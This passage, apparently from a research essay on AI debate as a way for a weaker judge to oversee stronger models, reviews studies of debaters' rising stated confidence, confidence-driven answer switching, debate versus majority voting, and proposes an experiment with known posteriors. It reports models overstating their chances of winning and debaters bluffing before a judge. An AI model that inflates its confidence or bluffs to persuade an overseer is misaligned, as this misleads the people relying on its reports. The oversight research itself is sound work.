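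Differences in ability can't explain this rise in confidence, because it also happened when models debated identical copies of themselves. The average chance of winning that they gave themselves rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50% and still rose to 57.1%. Each model gave its estimate after writing its own speech and before reading the opponent's latest one, which may have made its case look stronger. But a Bayesian would have allowed for this, because each model knew that its opponent was writing a speech too.

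These are probabilities of winning, and a debater could expect to win while doubting its own claim. The models are also well behind those of late 2026. Even so, Aaronson's result rules out such a predictable rise for Bayesians. The regulator would do better to record both systems' figures before the debate begins.

Confidence is also linked to which debater gives way. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect and stated how sure they were of their answers. They were told to be confident, and neither ever went below 60%. Each was more likely to switch to the other's answer when the other was more confident, and after switching it was often surer of that answer than the other model had been. The study couldn't separate the effect of better arguments from the effect of higher stated confidence. The debates did correct mistakes,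 mostly those of DeepSeek-R1, the less accurate model.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which offers some support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This helps a judge if one debater knows the answer and the other is bluffing. If both debaters believe their own approximate figures, both have this advantage, so it no longer favours the truth.

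### Debate or a vote

The regulator could ask several systems and go with the majority instead of judging a debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared majority voting with a different kind of debate, in which several models read each other's answers and revise their own, with no judge. The experiments used five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions.

| Average accuracy over the seven sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
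|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Much of the difference for Qwen came from arithmetic. Voting raised its accuracy there from 81% to 99%, but in the version of debate where every copy saw every answer, accuracy fell to 67% by the third round. On professional medicine questions, debate did slightly better than voting for Qwen and slightly worse for Llama.

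Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of belief. Suppose each copy gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It gives the right answer with probability 0.6, reads all five answers (including its own), and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is again 0.6. If all five are right, belief rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. Belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, so debate in this model doesn't move beliefs towards the truth on average.

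By contrast, a majority vote of five independent answers, each right 60% of the time, is right 68% of the time. With 101 such answers, it would be right about 98% of the time. But a vote magnifies a shared mistake, as it did with the panel of biased judges, so polling more copies could make the regulator more certain of the wrong figure.

The copies in this model count answers but don't use the reasons behind them, so the theorem has little bearing on debates in which one side can show the other, or a judge, a step that is wrong. When nobody can do that, a debate may be no more useful than this exchange of opinions. Choi and colleagues improved their debates by giving correct answers more influence than incorrect ones, but that requires some way to tell which answers are correct.

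### A direct test with known posteriors

An experiment on the regulator's problem would need debaters who can't compute the posterior, a judge with even less computing power, and researchers who know the correct answer. No study so far has combined all three. Michael and colleagues scored the judge's probabilities, but the debaters' advantage came from a text the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues used a weaker judge and hid nothing from it, but the answers were either right or wrong, and the debaters could solve most of the tasks. *CRAwDAD* is close in subject, since its models had to reason about causes and state their confidence, but they were trying to persuade each other rather than a judge.

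Bayesian networks would make it easy to adjust the difficulty, since raising the treewidth from 20 to 40 makes the largest table about a million times bigger. The researchers could compute the posterior in a data centre and give the debaters a small fraction of that computing power. For harder cases, they could use the network built from a product of two secret primes, where they know that the posterior is 2/3 and can make the primes as long as they like. The experiment would then go as follows:

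1. Two models receive the same network and evidence, and each estimates the posterior by a different method, such as sampling or ignoring weak connections.
2. They debate before a weaker judge, who can run short calculations on the network.
3. The judge reports a probability, and the researchers record the squared difference between it and the true posterior.
4. They repeat this at each level of difficulty, and compare the judge with one who hears a single model, one who works alone, and the plain average of the two opening estimates.

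Researchers who know the true posterior need far fewer cases to compare judges. Suppose the posterior is 0.8, and one judge reports 0.8 while another reports 0.5. The researchers can tell from that single case that the first judge's report is better. If they could see only whether the event happened, the first judge would get the worse Brier score in a fifth of cases, and they would need around 30 cases to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

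Averaging the two sides' answers is a hard baseline to beat. Suppose one system's answer is 0.8, the other's is 0.2, and one of them is exactly right. The average, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.09. A judge who adopts one side's answer has an error of 0 or 0.36, so she does better than the average only if she picks the right side more than 75% of the time. Judges of human debates about hidden stories were right 84% of the time, and Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 57.6% of the time. A judge who knows how reliable she is can instead move only part of the way from the average towards the side she favours. At 84% reliability, this would cut the expected squared error by 46% compared with averaging, but at 57.6% by only about 2%.

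The researchers should also separate networks in which one side could produce checkable evidence, such as formulas with many solutions, from networks in which neither could. If debate beat the average only in the first group, the judge would be benefiting from that evidence. A gain in the second group would be more surprising, because it would mean that weaker judges can recognise the better of two estimates even when neither debater can prove anything.
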